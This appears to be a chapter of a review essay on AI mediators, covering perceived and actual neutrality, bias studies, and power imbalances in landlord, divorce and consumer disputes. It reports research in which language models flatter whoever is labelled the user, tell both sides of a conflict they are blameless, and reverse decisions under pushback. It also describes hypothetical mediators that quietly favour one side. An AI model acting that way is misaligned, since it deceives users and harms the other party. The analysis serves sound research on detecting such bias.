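A trial with professional mediators would also need a measure of success they recognise. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 mediators who had almost 14 years' experience on average. Many judged their success by whether people could talk to each other again. One mediator described people who "agree to disagree" and go back to work with nothing in writing, an outcome that would earn both people zero points under Hale and Gratch's scoring.

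A researcher would have to ask the parties how they were doing some weeks later to find out whether an AI mediator had helped them, but Hale and Gratch's sellers and Bergen and Kraus's students all answered their last questions right after the session.

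## Whether an AI mediator is seen as neutral, and whether it is

The parties to a mediation can say whether they thought the mediator was fair, but not whether it would have treated them the same way if they had swapped places. A buyer might trust a mediator that favours sellers, or distrust one that favours nobody. Researchers study trust with questionnaires, but they have to compare the results of mediations to find bias.

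### What makes a process feel fair

Procedural justice is how fair people find the way a dispute was handled, apart from the outcome. Psychologists usually include at least three elements. Voice means people can tell their side, and someone considers it before anything is settled. Neutrality means the third party applies the same rules to both sides and relies on facts, not on who the people are. Respect means treating people politely and taking their concerns seriously.

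The jersey seller might have to give a refund and still think the mediation was fair. That would be more likely if the mediator listened to the complaint about the buyer's review, asked both sides for evidence and didn't treat the seller as a cheat. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites evidence that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. Mediators depend on being seen as fair even more than judges do, because the parties can leave.

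In a public opinion study, *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), participants counted neutrality among the benefits of AI in legal mediation, along with speed and low cost. Some expected AI to process information without bias and reach a fairer decision than a human.

### How people judge AI judges and mediators

Sela (2018), in *Can Computers Be Fair?*, compared how much procedural justice disputants experienced with software and with human third parties, in both online mediation and online arbitration. Including both was useful because a bad suggestion from a software mediator may only waste some time, while a bad decision from a software arbitrator could make a disputant lose the whole claim.

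In *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy (2026) cite Sela's study as one of those suggesting that acceptance of AI depends on who controls the outcome. They also cite a survey in which dispute resolution professionals gave an average score of 3.94 to an online platform for communicating with the court and the other parties, but 2.18 to using AI to help handle and decide cases. Evidence about AI judges may therefore make people seem more hostile to AI mediators than they are.

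The most detailed evidence concerns judges. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments in which Americans read short descriptions of legal proceedings, including consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. The descriptions varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the reasons for the decision. Overall, participants rated human judges as fairer than algorithms, a difference the researchers call the "human-AI fairness gap".

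Participants rated both human and AI judges as fairer when the judge offered a hearing, so people saw some point in speaking to a machine. They rated the two about equally fair when only the AI judge offered a hearing, or when its decision was easier to understand than the human judge's.

Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and voice for only 2%. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach similarly found that beliefs about accuracy partly explained how fair people considered human and algorithmic decisions in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. If accuracy is the main worry, the gap should shrink as people learn how well newer models perform.

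That prediction is harder to apply to mediation. An AI mediator could be more or less accurate about what a court would do, but there is no correct combination of a refund, two reviews and two apologies. The participants were also reading about other people's cases, and someone who has just been called a fraud may care more about being heard than a reader with nothing at stake does.

Labels also affect what people say they trust. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe experiments in which people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know which was which. Once they knew the source, they relied more on the lawyer.

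There is less evidence about trust in AI mediators themselves. In Bergen and Kraus's experiment, students prepared for a dispute with fictional roommates. Average trust in the mediator rose by almost the same amount with the first, more flattering version of the AI (from 2.80 to 3.47) as with professional mediators (from 3.09 to 3.73). Trust did not rise significantly with the second version of the AI, but the groups were too small to show that flattery caused the difference. The students also never saw how the AI would have spoken to their roommates, so they had little basis for judging its neutrality.

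An AI mediator can seem neutral and still have trouble persuading people. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), participants helped design an AI for teams whose members come from different fields. They were comfortable with it translating one field's terms for another, but saw it as less neutral when it gave advice or challenged the team, because it then had to judge between alternatives. Kovach and Love object to mediators giving opinions for a similar reason. The AI seemed impartial because it had no stake in the project, but participants thought a deadlocked team could dismiss its challenge because it would not share responsibility for the result.

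### Prejudice in private settings

Mediation had a problem with bias long before AI. In *Fairness and Formality* (1985), Richard Delgado and colleagues argued that informal procedures make prejudice more likely to affect results. A courtroom's audience, strict rules and robed judge remind people that they are supposed to treat others equally, so a prejudiced person may behave better there than in a private conversation without such rules. On this view, people from minorities may be better protected from prejudice in court than in mediation.

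LaFree and Rack (1996) tested this idea in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes in Mediated and Adjudicated Civil Cases*. Their study, part of the MetroCourt project, covered about 600 small claims in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Mediators handled some and judges decided the rest. For each case, the study compared the money the claimant received with the amount claimed.

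Claimants from ethnic minorities received less than white claimants, and respondents from minorities paid more. These differences were greater in mediation than in court, but they disappeared in mediation when both mediators were also from minorities.

The parties' own behaviour can cause a gap in mediated results. The other party may bargain harder against a minority claimant, or the claimant may expect less and ask for less. But the mediators' ethnicity also mattered, which it shouldn't have if the parties' behaviour explained the whole gap. Perhaps some white mediators pressed minority claimants harder, or minority claimants felt freer to refuse an offer in front of mediators they identified with.

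One study of one court can't settle the question, and few other studies have addressed it. More than 30 years after Delgado's article, Bachar and Hensler reviewed the evidence in *Does Alternative Dispute Resolution Facilitate Prejudice and Bias? We Still Don't Know* (2017) and found too few good studies, with mixed results, to answer it. Privacy is a large part of the difficulty, because researchers seldom know who settled for how much.

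Delgado's argument also applies to AI mediators. A chat window is private and informal, and the other party can be as prejudiced there as in a mediator's office. But software keeps a full record, so someone could later check whether similar people were treated similarly.

### What happened when hearings moved online

If people react to others' faces and voices, hiding these might reduce bias. Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy studied this in *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable?* (2020), using two Michigan district courts that had introduced online hearings for civil infractions (minor offences such as traffic violations). They compared in-person and online results by age, race and gender.

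After the researchers accounted for other differences, results in person varied with people's age and race but not their gender. Online, these gaps faded. The researchers cite a similar finding in medicine, where doctors who saw only clinical facts treated Black and white patients alike, but differences appeared once the files mentioned race.

Judges decided both the online and the in-person cases, so the study tests a change in how people communicated, not AI or mediation. As in the Ohio study, Prescott owns part of the company that makes the online system, Matterhorn.

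Hidden faces are only one possible explanation. The software takes everyone through a more uniform procedure, which leaves judges less room to treat people differently. Some people may explain themselves better in writing. Others can't easily spend half a day in court, and Mentovich and colleagues note that this burden falls disproportionately on people from minorities. People who use the online system may also differ in ways the data don't capture, which could affect the gaps. Mentovich and colleagues warn that judges may lose useful information when they don't meet people, and that online hearings may introduce other biases.

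Names, spelling and phrasing may suggest a person's background to a text-based AI mediator, even though it doesn't see faces. The model learned to interpret these cues from text that people wrote, so developers need to test the model itself for bias.

### Siding with whoever is asking

Language models tend to agree with the person using them, which researchers call sycophancy. This may mislead the user and, in a dispute, may also harm the other party.

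Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model favours the user's side in 60 disputes about matters such as dirty dishes, overhanging trees and inheritances. They wrote both parties' accounts from the same set of facts, labelled one "my side of the story" and the other "their side", and made the model choose between them. They also swapped the labels and the order of the accounts. A neutral model would have supported the same party in every version of a dispute.

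GPT-4.1 and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, both favoured whoever was labelled as the user. Christian and Mazor measured the effect in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one side. Changing the label shifted GPT-4.1's preference by 9.34 logits on average, enough to turn a 1% chance of siding with someone into a 99% chance. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, while Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60, by 16.10 logits on average.

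Asking models to be neutral did not make them neutral. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user, by 5.94 logits on average. Qwen stayed heavily biased towards the user under every instruction they tried. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better, but a developer who instructs a mediator to be neutral, as Hale and Gratch did, needs to check that the instruction works.

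Hiding the user's identity worked better. Christian and Mazor gave a fresh copy of the model the same two accounts labelled with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and passed its answer to the original model. GPT-4.1 followed that answer in 79% of cases. It did so more often when the answer favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%), so some bias remained.

A developer can use the same idea in a joint conversation by giving both parties neutral labels from the beginning. This is impossible in a caucus, because the conversation reveals which party the model is talking to. *DLawBench* (2026) shows the risk in tests where models interview a client and then write a legal memo. The models often took the client's unverified account as their starting point and used their legal knowledge to support it. Some memos covered the facts well but failed to correct the client's disputed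 beliefs. A mediator that did the same might accept the buyer's account in one caucus and the seller's in the next.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) defines a version of this problem, moral sycophancy, as telling both sides of a conflict that they are not at fault when each describes it separately. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests for it with 1,591 pairs of accounts based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each pair describes one conflict from the original poster's side and from the other party's, and the test counts how often a model clears both.

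A mediator that flattered both sides equally would treat them alike but could still ruin the mediation. In the earlier example, the jersey buyer and seller could settle for anything between $30 and $60 if both knew that the buyer had an 80% chance of winning. Suppose the mediator flatters each of them in private, until the buyer believes the buyer's chance is 90% and the seller believes it is 10%. The buyer then won't take less than $37.50 and the seller won't pay more than $7.50, so they can no longer agree, even though neither has any complaint about the mediator.

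Experiments suggest that the worry is realistic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people talked with an AI model about a real conflict from their past, and those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Sycophancy also led people to trust the AI more. If a developer chose between versions of a mediator by asking each party how much they trusted it, the developer could therefore end up with the version that made the parties more stubborn.

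Some sympathy is useful. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that language models validated people's feelings in 76% of their answers to personal questions, more often than human advisers did. A human mediator might also tell the buyer that the mix-up sounds upsetting. The mediator can do this and stay neutral if they would say something similar to the seller and don't imply that either is right.

A mediator built on a general-purpose model may inherit that model's habits. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested a small open model, SmolLM3 3B, at several stages of its training. The test used forum posts by people whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. The model validated the poster in 4.7% of replies before it was trained on example answers, 62.0% afterwards, and 52.7% once training was finished. The largest increase therefore came before the stage in which developers train a model on people's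 preferences between answers, where many would look for the cause.

A mediator may also flatter the parties unequally. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* cites earlier research in which sycophancy varied with the user's language and was especially high for Hispanic personas. If the buyer and seller write in different languages, a mediator might encourage one more than the other without anyone intending it.

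### Names, speaking order and skilled arguments

Christian and Mazor also tested models for racial and gender bias. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and found that both models' answers changed when only the person's race and gender were changed. Three instructions to disregard these details reduced the average bias between groups, but both models still favoured Black applicants. The models were therefore not neutral, though the racial bias ran in the opposite direction to the one Delgado feared.

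The instructions also made individual answers worse. Christian and Mazor compared each answer with the one the model gave when the description omitted race and gender. Without the instructions, GPT-4.1's answers differed from these blind answers by 3.85 logits on average. Telling the model to ignore race and gender raised the difference to 4.64, and asking it to imagine not knowing them raised it to 9.24. A developer who looked only at the averages for each group would have thought the instructions helped.

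*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses a similar test with 3,000 invented decisions in ten fields. It swaps the name James Smith for Jamal Washington, for example, or an MIT degree for one from a state university. It also includes 300 cases based on real criminal justice records. GPT-5.2's answers changed more often on these than answers did on the invented cases overall, so tests with invented cases may underestimate how often such details change a model's answers.

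A mediator doesn't usually give yes-or-no verdicts, so any bias would be harder to see. It might propose a slightly lower refund for one buyer, or ask one party to compromise first. A developer could look for bias by running the jersey dispute hundreds of times with different names and comparing the terms the mediator suggests.

The order in which the parties appear can also affect who wins. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had language models judge 15 difficult cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the real judges. Other models wrote arguments for both sides. Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judging model. For the largest commercial models, the range was 11% to 18%.

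Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Without any arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs of the same case would differ at most about 6% of the time. Reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions, which suggests a real effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could differ by chance up to 15% of the time. Reversing the order changed 11% of its decisions, so the order may have had no effect.

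Smaller models did worse, and the 58% came from GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tests models as judges of writing, found a similar weakness. When researchers swapped the order of the two texts, the models kept their verdicts in only 64.8% of comparisons. They chose the first text both times in 15.0% and the second text both times in 4.2%. Comparing texts differs from mediating, but developers often use small models for frequent judgments because they are cheap. Hale and Gratch, for example, used GPT-5 mini to decide when their mediator should speak.

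In many disputes, the person who complains speaks first. A model that favours the first speaker would then favour buyers over sellers, or creditors over debtors. The developer can run each assessment with the parties in both orders and discard it if the result changes. This removes the effect of order on the assessment, but not on the rest of the conversation.

Suttle and Lillis also found that models responded to the advocate's skill. With large commercial models as judges, the strongest advocate beat the weakest about 66% to 79% of the time. Every advocate argued both sides of the same cases, so this advantage came from how they argued rather than from which side they argued. Judges should respond to better arguments, but a mediator with the same tendency would help whichever party could afford better advice.

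Suttle and Lillis also tested how models respond to pushback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first decided a case without any arguments. When they started again and gave it an argument for the other side, it reached a different conclusion 11% of the time. When they instead gave the same argument as a reply to its first decision, it changed its decision 55% of the time. The law and the argument were the same, so Claude was apparently responding to being contradicted. GPT-5.1 changed its decision after pushback 11% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. A mediator that gave way as often as Claude did would favour whichever party argued with it more.

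### Whether a biased mediator is easier to believe

Some scholars of international conflict doubt that a mediator should be neutral. Governments often mediate between an ally and another country. *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca, 2023) summarises Andrew Kydd's well-known argument that such an alliance can make a mediator more believable.

Suppose the seller in the jersey dispute expects to win in court, and the mediator warns that the buyer has an 80% chance of winning. A mediator whose only goal was a settlement would have a reason to say this whether or not it was true, because a worried seller offers more. A seller who realised this would ignore the warning. But a mediator whose goal was for the seller to keep as much money as possible would have no reason to exaggerate the risk, so the seller could believe the warning.

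In Kydd's model, an impartial mediator has no favourite but always prefers peace to continued conflict. An AI mediator that aims for settlement is in much the same position, so parties who know its aim have good reason to doubt what it tells them about each other. A mediator that also cared about telling the truth would not have this problem.

Rauchhaus, using a model similar to Kydd's, concluded that biased and impartial mediators can both succeed but that impartial ones do better. Kydd attributed his disagreement with Rauchhaus to their different definitions of bias.

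Salamanca removes the mediator's reason to lie by having it commit in advance to a rule, known to both sides, for passing on information. One party has private information, and the other has to make a decision. In a civil war, for example, rebels know how strong they are, and the government has to decide what reforms to offer. The mediator meets the rebels privately, then gives the government a recommendation that deliberately blurs what they said. The rebels can be more honest because the government can't use the information fully against them.

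Bias in this model means choosing a rule that favours one side on average. In most situations bias makes no difference. If the rebels are likely to gain from lying, no mediator can help. If they are unlikely to gain from lying but the two sides want very different things, only a mediator biased towards the government succeeds. A mediator biased towards the rebels would protect them by telling the government nothing. Salamanca notes that this fits Svensson's data on civil wars, where mediators who favoured the government were effective and those who favoured the rebels had no significant effect.

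An AI mediator might make such a commitment more convincingly than a person could, since its developer can publish the rule and let others test whether the system follows it. But a language model won't follow a written rule perfectly. The parties would also have to accept a mediator that sometimes gives them less precise information than it has.

A mediator's bias matters more in everyday disputes than in wars. If a jersey shop's AI system recommended a refund, the shop might believe it, but the buyer would have little reason to believe the same system if it recommended accepting less. Countries sometimes put up with a biased mediator because it can offer something else they want, such as security guarantees, but a shop's AI has nothing comparable to offer the buyer.

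### Equal approval from both sides

Another possibility is to define neutrality by what the two sides accept. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* (2025) describes "maximum equal approval", which the researcher Jonathan Stray proposed for political questions. An answer counts as neutral if it represents each side fairly and the same percentage of people on each side approve of it.

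The proposal allows a neutral AI to change people's opinions. Stray points out that a system built never to change anyone's mind would have to lie or leave things out. So a mediator that told the jersey buyer about an 80% chance of winning could count as neutral if sellers and buyers both thought it had treated them fairly, even though the news helps the buyer.

A single dispute involves only two people, so a developer would have to measure approval over many cases. Suppose 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers approve of one version of a mediator, while 85% of buyers and 75% of sellers approve of another. A rule requiring equal approval would favour the first version, even though approval of the second is higher in both groups. The developer could instead compare approval in each version's less satisfied group and choose the second version, because 75% is higher than 70%. This applies the highest-minimum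 rule to approval instead of points.

The parties would also have to rate the same messages. Otherwise a mediator could earn high and equal approval by privately telling each side that it was right. If each side could read everything the mediator told the other, flattery would be much less effective, but the mediator could no longer hold confidential caucuses.

People can manipulate approval ratings too. A trade association could urge its members to rate a fair mediator poorly until the developer made it more favourable to sellers. Tech and Social Cohesion mentions this kind of manipulation as a risk, along with the question of who decides which views are legitimate.

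Equal approval may also be the wrong goal when one side is usually at fault. If most complaints against a shop were justified, the shop might dislike a mediator for rightly helping buyers recover their money. Tech and Social Cohesion prefers multi-partiality, peacebuilders' term for engaging fairly with every side without treating them all as morally equivalent. This allows the mediator to listen carefully to a dishonest seller and still point out that the listing was false, but it doesn't give developers a number to measure.

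### When people trust a mediator that favours one side

A party that distrusts a mediator can ask for advice elsewhere or refuse its suggestions. Distrust therefore protects people from a biased mediator, but it can also lead them to reject a good settlement proposed by a fair one. Suppose the jersey buyer's claim is worth $30 after costs, and the seller offers $45. If an honest mediator calls this a good offer, but the buyer distrusts the advice and goes to court, the buyer will be $15 worse off on average.

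Suppose the mediator favours sellers and persuades the buyer that the claim is worth only $7.50. A suspicious buyer might still refuse an offer of $10, but a trusting buyer would accept it and lose $20.

The trusting buyer is also unlikely to find out, because no court decides what the claim was worth. The buyer might say that the mediator listened, explained everything politely and got a better offer than expected. The developer would see a settlement and a satisfied customer. An openly biased mediator does less damage because people can allow for its bias, as they do with a salesperson.

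The MetroCourt project found that women from ethnic minorities were among the people most satisfied with human mediation, although they tended to get the worst financial results. They may have valued other things about the process, such as the chance to speak. But a court that relied on satisfaction surveys would have concluded that mediation served them especially well.

Questionnaires could miss the same kind of bias in an AI mediator, especially if flattery makes people trust the mediator more. A developer would be more likely to find the bias by rerunning the same dispute with the parties' names, labels and speaking order swapped, and checking whether the buyer still gets the same advice.

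## What a mediator owes the weaker party

An AI mediator could pass every test for bias and still help write a one-sided deal, because the parties are rarely equally strong. One may have less to lose if the talks fail, know more about the law, argue with more skill and confidence, frighten the other, or have been through the same kind of dispute hundreds of times. The right help for the weaker party depends on which of these advantages the other has. Explaining the law is useful to a tenant who doesn't know it, but does little for one who knows it and can't afford to miss a day's work for court.

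### A better walk-away value

When neither side expected any points without a deal, the Nash rule gave the jersey buyer a full refund and removed only the buyer's review. Suppose the seller can expect 40 points without a deal, while the buyer still expects none. The seller's gain is then only the points above 40. Every deal in the table includes both apologies.

| Deal | Buyer's score (gain) | Seller's score (gain) | Product of gains |
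|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, only buyer's review removed | 70 (+70) | 61.1 (+21.1) | 1,477 |
| Partial refund, only buyer's review removed | 41.5 (+41.5) | 80.55 (+40.55) | 1,683 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed | 57.5 (+57.5) | 64.85 (+24.85) | 1,429 |

The rule now selects a partial refund with the seller's review left up. It applies the same formula to both sides, but the buyer loses half the refund, and the only change is in how well the seller can do without a deal.

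Forty points is realistic, since the average seller put 38.9 points on keeping the money, which is what happens by default if the buyer never sues. The rule also selected this deal when the seller was certain to win in court, so a dishonest seller whose buyer can't afford to sue may get the same terms as an honest seller with a winning case.

### Repeat players

Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) divides the parties who use courts into one-shotters, such as a spouse in a divorce or someone injured in a car accident, and repeat players, such as insurers and finance companies. A typical repeat player expects many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to plan for the long run.

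A repeat player, meaning a party that faces many similar disputes, has some advantages before a dispute begins. A landlord with 200 flats writes the lease, sets the deposit, and has a lawyer who knows the court's forms. A repeat player can also more easily risk losing a single case. Suppose an injured driver has an even chance of winning $10,000. An insurer with thousands of such claims can treat this one as costing $5,000 on average, while the driver might accept $3,500 to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Repeat players can also settle the cases they expect to lose and take the strong ones to court, so the precedents gradually come to favour them.

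They also get to know the staff. Galanter cites a study of a small claims court where the clerk arranged the schedule around frequent creditors and seemed more receptive to their accounts than to those of debtors, who were strangers. *Most Give High Ratings for Mediator Fairness, Trust in Mediator* (Henry, 2024) describes a survey in which one tenant had a similar worry about mediation, suspecting the mediator of favouring the landlord because the two "were familiar with one another".

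Galanter presents these ideas as speculative and admits exceptions. A one-shotter who will never deal with the other side again can fight without fear of reprisal. The jersey buyer, for example, can post a furious review and shop elsewhere.

### Fear and coercion

The law professor Trina Grillo set out the dangers of mediation for women in *The Mediation Alternative* (1991). She wrote mainly about California, which required separating parents to mediate custody disputes. Mediators there often wanted parents to look to the future instead of assigning blame. Grillo argued that this stopped a woman from explaining what her husband had done and why it should matter, and made her anger look like the problem. Women who had learned to put relationships before their own interests might also concede too much in a process that rewards compromise.

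Grillo objected mainly to compulsory mediation, and she thought mediation could work well for people who freely chose it. Her account of how women are brought up doesn't fit every woman, and it fits some men. But her objection to suppressing anger applies to any software that calms people down. If an AI mediator turns "you left me alone with the children for three weeks" into "I'd like to discuss the schedule", it removes both the hostility and a fact that could affect custody.

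Violence makes the problem more serious. *The Dangers of Mediation in Domestic Violence Cases* (Krieger, 2002) argues that compulsory mediation turns abuse back into a private matter and makes abusers less accountable. Slate's *Breaking Up Is Hard Enough To Do* (2010) replies that excluding victims from mediation probably hurts them, because the alternative may be cross-examination in court, which one woman said ten years later was still the worst experience of her life. Slate would let victims mediate if the programme screens for violence, watches for imbalances of power and uses separate rooms where necessary.

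Krieger objects to forcing victims into mediation and Slate objects to keeping them out, so a programme that finds out about the abuse and then lets the victim choose would meet both objections. But abuse is hard to detect. Garcia Ayala and colleagues cite evidence that some screening tools for partner violence detect as few as 30% of cases. One of the mediators they interviewed, Ivy, thought a session had gone well until the husband sent a message saying that his wife was verbally abusive.

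An AI mediator could interview each person separately before the talks, but it can't tell who else is reading the screen. A direct question about violence might endanger someone whose partner checks their phone. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined a screening agent that also analysed voices and faces, and concluded that it could mistake the victim for the abuser, because an abuser may appear calm and cooperative while a frightened victim seems incoherent or hostile. They suggest that the software flag possible evidence of coercion for a human mediator to assess.

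After screening, a mediator can change the process instead of refusing to mediate. When Resolution Systems Institute screened for domestic violence in its eviction mediation programme, it kept the parties in separate Zoom rooms in six mediations. It also arranged an early caucus, a support person and a female mediator in one case each. Eight of the mediations ended in agreement, and in seven of those the tenant agreed to move out. These tenants got more time to leave and a chance to avoid the costs of an eviction, but there were too few cases to tell whether the precautions improved the terms.

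### Landlords and tenants

Eviction cases combine most of these imbalances. The landlord often has a lawyer who handles evictions every week, while the tenant usually has no lawyer and may be about to lose a home. In Kane County, Illinois, mediation resolved more than a quarter of the eviction cases filed in 2025, according to Resolution Systems Institute's *Mediation Program Settled Over 25% of All Evictions Filed in Kane County* (2026).

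Settlement terms can become much worse for tenants while the settlement rate barely changes, as happened in New Hampshire's programme after public rental assistance ended in late 2022. Before then, 25 of 37 mediations ended in agreement (68%), and afterwards 100 of 138 did (72%). But Henry reports that 21 of the 23 agreements made in October and November let the tenant stay, compared with only 56 of the 100 made later. *COVID's ERA and Beyond* (Sullivan, 2026) gives lower figures for the same programme, a fall from 62% to 31%. Either way, the share of tenants who kept their homes fell sharply, while a developer who watched only the settlement rate would have seen a slight improvement.

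The likely reason is that assistance paid the landlord and kept the tenant housed, so both sides could get what they most wanted. Without it, a tenant who couldn't pay the arrears had little to offer except leaving, and no mediation technique could make up for the missing money.

Results from Philadelphia suggest the same. Sullivan reports that landlords later filed for eviction in 7.4% of cases where the parties received rental assistance and 42.2% of those where they didn't. Among parties who received assistance and reached an agreement, the rate was 4.2% with mediation and 1.8% without. Mediation may not have caused the higher rate, because people who can agree without a mediator probably have easier disputes.

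WHYY's *Philly's heralded eviction diversion program is considered a win-win* reports that nearly 80% of about 3,000 mediations in Philadelphia ended in agreement. Some agreements let the tenant stay, and others had the tenant move out, which the programme calls a "graceful exit". Moving out may be a good result for a tenant who would otherwise have lost in court but a bad one for a tenant with a strong defence, and the figures don't distinguish between these cases.

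### How far to step in

Suppose a tenant owes $3,000 in rent. The landlord's lawyer proposes repayment at $500 a month for six months, on top of the normal rent, in return for dismissing the case "without prejudice". The tenant answers "I don't mind" to each term.

The mildest response is to treat both sides alike, giving them equal time and asking each whether they have any questions. This respects the tenant as an adult who may have already weighed the options. Irvine complains that stories about helpless weaker parties patronise women, minorities and poor people, who are often capable of using mediation well. But equal treatment can leave the lawyer's advantage in place, because the lawyer knows that "without prejudice" means the landlord can file the case again, and the tenant may not know enough to ask.

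Next, the mediator can inform both sides. *Tips for Managing Power Imbalances Between Landlord Attorneys and Tenants* (Wang, Shack and Henry, 2026) advises mediators to explain each term in plain language and have the tenant say what will happen under it, because a nod may only mean that the tenant has given up. It also warns about cases filed only to recover the property. A tenant in such a case may agree to move out, believing that this also clears the $3,000, and then find that the landlord can still sue for it.

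There is a strong case that informing people protects their choice, since nobody can weigh terms they have misunderstood. The landlord's lawyer can fairly object that only the tenant learns anything new. The mediator can partly answer this by explaining the terms in front of both sides and inviting the lawyer to correct any mistakes. The landlord also gains if the tenant understands the payment plan well enough to keep to it. Telling the tenant about a possible defence, such as the landlord's failure to make repairs, is harder to justify because it gives the tenant a reason to reject the deal. Informing a party can also mean lowering unrealistic hopes, which Irvine thinks may be in that party's own interest.

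Coaching goes further. The mediator might meet the tenant privately, work out that the tenant can afford $250 a month, and help the tenant ask for a year to pay. Without that help, the tenant may have no real option but to accept or refuse the lawyer's offer. But the mediator is then helping one side bargain against the other. A tenant in Henry's survey praised a mediator who "basically fought for us to get it", which is what a landlord would complain about. An AI mediator could openly offer both sides the same coaching, but if the landlord's lawyer accepted, the tenant might still be at a disadvantage.

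Mediators disagree about this. Stephen, another of the mediators interviewed by Garcia Ayala and colleagues, recalled a divorce in which "the husband wanted the wife on the street". Stephen persuaded the husband to accept an agreement that Stephen considered fair. Sophie, who also mediates divorces, won't push people towards an agreement, and asked, "Who am I to be telling them how they should resolve their situation?" An AI mediator trained on both their transcripts would have no consistent answer.

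A mediator can also refuse to record a deal that falls below a minimum standard, which the law sometimes sets. According to the City of Philadelphia, a 2020 law waived certain fees, such as late fees, and let tenants repay arrears over at least nine months. Spread evenly over nine months, a $3,000 debt comes to about $333 a month instead of $500. A mediator who enforces such a rule is applying a standard chosen by elected officials, not a personal view of fairness. But a rigid minimum can block a deal the tenant wants, such as faster repayment in return for the landlord permanently dropping the case.

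A floor protects the weaker party against a moderately strong opponent but can hurt them against a very strong one. In the jersey dispute, with the seller's walk-away value at 40, a floor of 50 points for each side rules out the partial refund that gives the buyer 41.5. The Nash rule then returns to a full refund with only the buyer's review removed. The seller still has a reason to accept, since this deal gives them 61.1 points. But if the seller could get more than about 65 points by walking away, no deal would both meet the floor and be acceptable to the seller. The buyer would then get nothing, even though a deal worth 41.5 points to them would have been available without the floor.

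The mediator's last resort is to end the mediation. If one party is agreeing out of fear, that party isn't making a free choice that the mediator should protect. But stopping affects the two sides differently. The jersey seller keeps the $75, and a tenant may have to go to a hearing without a lawyer.

Ana, a divorce mediator in the same study, will take a case with signs of domestic violence if the victim clearly wants to proceed and can do so safely. She described clients who knowingly give up money or rights they might win in court because they want to get out of the marriage. A mediator with a strict floor on what a party can accept would refuse to write that agreement, and an automatic screening system might stop the talks before they began. Either could keep the victim married to the abuser for longer. But a frightened person might say the same thing after a threat. Ana has to tell the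 two apart, and an AI mediator that can't should bring in a person to decide.

### Noticing a lopsided deal

Some mediators would like AI to say what they feel unable to say. Sophie told the researchers that people sometimes overestimate how well they would do elsewhere. She doesn't think a mediator may correct them, but an AI could give them a probability: "AI can do that. I can't do that." But an opinion is no more neutral when it comes from software instead of a person. Another mediator, Lina, saw the risk when a negotiation got stuck around a settlement figure that an AI had suggested.

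AI models can at least recognise when one side has conceded more. De Palo's *More Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scripted mediation between two invented companies. AI Horizon had commissioned a language model from Quantum Cognition, then refused to pay an $8 million invoice because the model made things up. Horizon demanded $95 million in damages, and Quantum denied liability. In the settlement, Quantum made a carefully worded apology and Horizon paid to retrain the model.

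The organisers gave the script to ChatGPT and Claude in stages. In both models' analyses, Quantum did better, because it was paid and largely avoided liability while Horizon made more concessions. De Palo still calls the settlement balanced, since Horizon protected its reputation and both companies avoided an expensive arbitration.

These judgments are compatible. Horizon may have conceded more because its $95 million claim was weak, in which case an unequal settlement could be fair. To judge that, the models would have needed a good estimate of what an arbitrator would have awarded. De Palo also suggests that Horizon could have tied its payments to measurable improvements in the model. That is sensible in hindsight, but a mediator who suggested it to Horizon during the talks would have been coaching one side. Two companies with lawyers need such coaching much less than a tenant without a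 lawyer does.

### When both sides bring AI advisers

AI advisers could narrow the gap. A tenant who would never pay a lawyer to look at a six-month payment plan can ask a chatbot what "without prejudice" means. Going from no advice to decent advice probably helps more than going from good to excellent.

But the landlord may have a better adviser, and Suttle and Lillis found that language models acting as judges tended to side with the more skilful advocate. An adviser can also work out which exaggeration would help a client, such as the moderate one that helped the jersey seller at an honest buyer's expense.

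An AI mediator also gives repeat players a new advantage. A large landlord's adviser could put the same dispute to it a thousand times, with different opening offers and wording, and learn which ones get the best terms, while each tenant gets one attempt. No lawyer can rehearse against a human mediator like this. A developer could limit automated access and check whether frequent users get better terms over time in similar cases.

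The mediator could ask both sides the same factual questions and restate their arguments in the same plain format before assessing them. This would reduce the effect of polished writing, but it wouldn't supply an argument the tenant's adviser had missed, and it wouldn't expose a bluff. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined a tool that displays each side's position and the range where they might agree. A lawyer could shrink that range by making an extreme demand, because the tool would treat the demand as genuine.

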